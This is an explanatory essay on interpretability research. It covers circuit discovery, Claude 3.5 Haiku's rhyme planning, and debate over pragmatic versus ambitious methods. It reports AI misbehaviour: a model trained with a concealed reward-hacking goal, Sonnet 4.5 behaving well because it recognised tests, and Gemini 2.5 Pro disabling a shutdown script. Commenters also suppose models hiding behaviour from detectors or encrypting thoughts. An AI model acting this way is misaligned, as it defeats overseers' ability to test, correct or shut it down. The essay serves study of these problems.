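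### Comparing two circuits in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find a whole circuit in CodeLlama-13B automatically, but people explained almost none of it. The researchers still learned something by comparing two circuits, one from prompts with instructions to evaluate a Boolean expression and one from prompts with worked examples.

Each circuit kept less than 0.04% of the model's edges. About 650 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller circuit, were also in the larger one. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt, and the shared edges alone did significantly better than chance. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

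People chose the task and wrote the prompt pairs, but they didn't have to label any components to reach this conclusion. However, the comparison can't show what the shared edges do. Both kinds of prompt contain similar expressions and call for similar answers, so some of the overlap may come from reading the expression and writing the result rather than from the logic in between.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

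Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it writes a rhyming couplet. Anthropic released the model in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. It was capable, but one of the smaller commercial models of its time.

The prompt's first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise. On this view, it would write most of the line without a target and look for a word that fits the rhyme and the meaning only at the end. They computed a graph for the word "rabbit" and found something else. Important features were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line:

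1. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the line, these candidates promote features that make the model output "rabbit".

"Rabbit" might be active on the line break only because the poem mentions a carrot. This explanation is less likely because "habit" is also active there, and it rhymes with "rabbit" but has nothing to do with carrots.

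The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at different tokens. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also computed a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line, in which the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku produced a different transition that suited "habit". This is the best evidence for planning, because a feature that only predicted the last word would not need to affect the words before it.

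The researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the corresponding word, and the rest of the line was often completely different. For example, a line about the peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

These experiments show that Haiku can write towards a word it represents in advance. How often it does so without intervention is less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their transcoder had no features for some of the planned words.

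A program computed the graphs, but people interpreted them. They chose the poem, grouped the features, noticed that the line break mattered, and decided to trace "like" as well. The "green" feature came from a graph for another poem. Grouping the first graph's features automatically might have produced a group called "rabbit" without leading anyone to make the graph for "like", which supplied the best evidence.

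The features behind rhyming look messier in smaller open models. In their 2025 review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues report that models predicting a rhyme for "bent" seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the exact rhyme. They can't tell whether the models combine rough rules this way or whether the transcoders have split one rhyme feature into pieces. They say findings from the small open models are often less "exciting" than those from Haiku, and they list as open questions when models form plans and how rich those plans can be.

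### A model with a hidden goal

The other case is the model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Its training text described a fictional study of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of them and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also acted on biases it had not been trained to act on, such as the preference for a second rhyme after a poem.

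Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. The training data included ordinary text and the descriptions of the fictional study, but no conversations between a user and an assistant. One feature represented the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only at mentions of the study or its biases.

They then tested this feature on 100 short questions and statements. When they formatted these as conversations, the feature was active on all 100, compared with one without the formatting. The model had apparently tied the biases to the role of the assistant, so it represented them whatever the user asked.

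To learn whether the model uses this information, the researchers traced biased answers and then suppressed the bias features.

| Behaviour | Normal | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the second rhyme | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows come from only 50 samples per condition, but the drops are too large to be chance.

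In the most informative example, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", which suggests that the hidden goal caused the original answer. In the graph, however, the bias features contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and other cooking topics promoted chocolate more strongly, through paths that bypassed the bias features. The researchers had trained the model directly to add chocolate to recipes, and it seems to have learned this as a fixed habit alongside the general goal. Changing the bias features alone would not have revealed the habit, and a developer who removed only the goal might have left the habit in place.

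The set-up made the goal much easier to find than it might be in practice. Lindsey and colleagues knew what the goal was, and the transcoder's training text described it, which probably helped the transcoder learn a recognisable feature for the biases. Researchers looking for a goal that a model acquired by accident might have neither advantage. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method may sometimes "get lucky" but would quite likely miss important safety-relevant computation.

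### What Anthropic used in later audits

Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Haiku study, also led the team that used interpretability to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. The method that worked in the audit did not use attribution graphs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the case.

On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well on them partly for that reason. The tests could no longer show how it would behave elsewhere. Lindsey's team reduced this effect with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. A common way to compute one is

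v = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on similar texts without it)

To weaken the concept, a researcher replaces the activation x with x − αv at one layer while the model runs, where α sets the strength. This requires example texts and some forward passes, but no transcoder. People choose the texts, the layer and the strength.

Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8% of cases with the vector for recognising tests subtracted, compared with 0% without steering. The higher figure is a useful correction, but not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate could be higher if that awareness were fully removed. Subtracting a vector can also disturb other parts of the computation. Comparing the result with that of subtracting random vectors of the same size helps to separate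 this disturbance from the effect of reduced test awareness.

Lindsey's team also tried sparse autoencoder features, which did no better than steering. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue that researchers should try simple methods first.

The choice makes sense for an audit because a graph explains one token on one prompt, and the team needed to change the model's behaviour across many whole conversations. They also already knew which concept they wanted to weaken, so they didn't need a method for discovering it. Google DeepMind says the same team also audited Claude Opus 4.5, and describes its general approach as a free mixture of features, probes, steering and prefills (openings that a researcher writes for the model's answer). The program computes activations, and the researcher decides what to try next.

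Anthropic's later research has also produced tools for reading representations. In July 2026, Gurnee and others at the company published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory about the brain, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe such information, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning, but are unaware of most other brain activity.

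The paper reports a comparable division inside a language model. In a band of intermediate layers, it identifies a set of representations whose content the model can report. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the researchers found these representations with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients that shows how each output responds to small changes in each input. The tool doesn't need a person to trace a circuit first. Hugging Face reproduced a small example on an open model.

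Most of the public interest concerned consciousness. Hugging Face concludes that the result shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with Lindsey. Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to a review of work in progress than to an independent replication.

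If only some of a model's activity is reportable, a lens designed to find that part may miss other computations that matter for reverse engineering. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, for example, Haiku said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used parallel paths to compute the last digit and the rough size of the sum. The lens may help a researcher read what a model is representing, but explaining how the model computes it still requires a circuit.

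### Public tools for large open models

Outside researchers can't run these tools on Claude's internal values, but they can study open models through the website Neuronpedia. Its list of models includes several large ones:

| Model | Developer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Meta |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen AI |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba |
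| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek |

A model can appear in this list even if users can't generate an attribution graph for it. The site lists sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B (from Goodfire) and Olmo 3 32B, which give features but not the computational steps between them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides both transcoders and autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. As of Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 review, the public circuit-tracer library supported only models with up to about 4 billion parameters.

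Neuronpedia's newest featured tools include the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic designed to translate a model's activations into text. The site also features HeadVis for attention heads and a version of circuit tracing that covers attention. Circuit research continues, but a researcher with a large open model will often find it easier to look up features or steer the model than to trace a circuit. Goodfire likewise trained an autoencoder rather than transcoders on Kimi K2 Thinking.

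### Practical tasks or complete mechanisms?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers should put more effort into practical methods and less into complete reverse engineering, partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. It reduced the error, but couldn't tell how small an error would be good enough or what a user would gain.

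The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Results on making models forget information were similarly poor. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as hidden goals and implicit planning. It recommends building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

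The team calls such tests proxy tasks. A proxy task has a measurable result and stands in for a more important aim, such as detecting deception in future models. Researchers should try the simplest methods on it first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if these fail.

In one example, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model was solving maths problems and had been told both to finish them and to allow the shutdown. They read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not examine the model's internals, partly because doing so would have been expensive.

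This was a sensible way to start, and the changed prompt was a proper experimental test. But it might not be enough for a model that recognises tests, because such a model could also comply once the prompt makes the expected behaviour clear. Lindsey's team had met this problem with Sonnet 4.5.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues more broadly for complete mechanisms, though he concedes that current circuits fail his strictest tests. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and together they can suggest a misleading explanation. A real debugger would show the programmer which assumptions were wrong. He adds that a fix nobody understands can stop working without warning, and that many practical methods are certain to break eventually.

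A commenter on his post explains one way this could happen. If developers detect bad behaviour using a signal from inside a model, and then choose or train models that give a better signal, they also favour models that hide the behaviour from the detector. Another commenter imagines a model that encrypts its thoughts so that researchers can't read them. Completely understanding the model might still reveal how it hides its thoughts, but neither commenter has evidence that researchers could reach that understanding in time.

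Google DeepMind accepts part of this criticism. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, which could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for cases where a method could succeed on the task without solving the real problem. This is good advice for any benchmark, but it works only if somebody thinks of the relevant failure.

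The team's other answer is that the alternative, near-complete reverse engineering, still feels far out of reach. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers his most ambitious earlier vision for the field probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Results on large models support the doubt that complete reverse engineering is feasible. Detailed manual work only partly explained Chinchilla's heads, and the Haiku graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts.

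*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the practical approach favors the wrong methods. Interpretability methods need extra work to access and explain a model's internal values. If researchers judge them against methods that take less work on narrow tasks, they will keep the methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example. A user can't trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the program that writes the explanation can describe thoughts the model never had.

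Google DeepMind replies that understanding can itself be the task used to test a method. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask others to find it. They can also use an explanation to make a prediction and check whether it fails. The team says it would welcome ambitious methods that succeed on such tests, and it recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders.

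This narrows the disagreement, and the two Anthropic cases suggest when each method is useful. Steering was the better choice for Sonnet 4.5, where the team could name the concept and needed to suppress it. For the model that recommended chocolate in soup, steering gave an incomplete answer that looked complete, and the graph showed the other cause. A laboratory that used only quick methods such as steering would have no obvious way to notice that it had missed a cause.

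The two sides differ most on how long to wait for results. Google DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and says its case rests partly on the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive fairly soon. One of the commenters who defend complete mechanisms would call a direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. If AI systems could do most of that work, ten years of research might take far less time, and the ambitious approach would be easier to defend.
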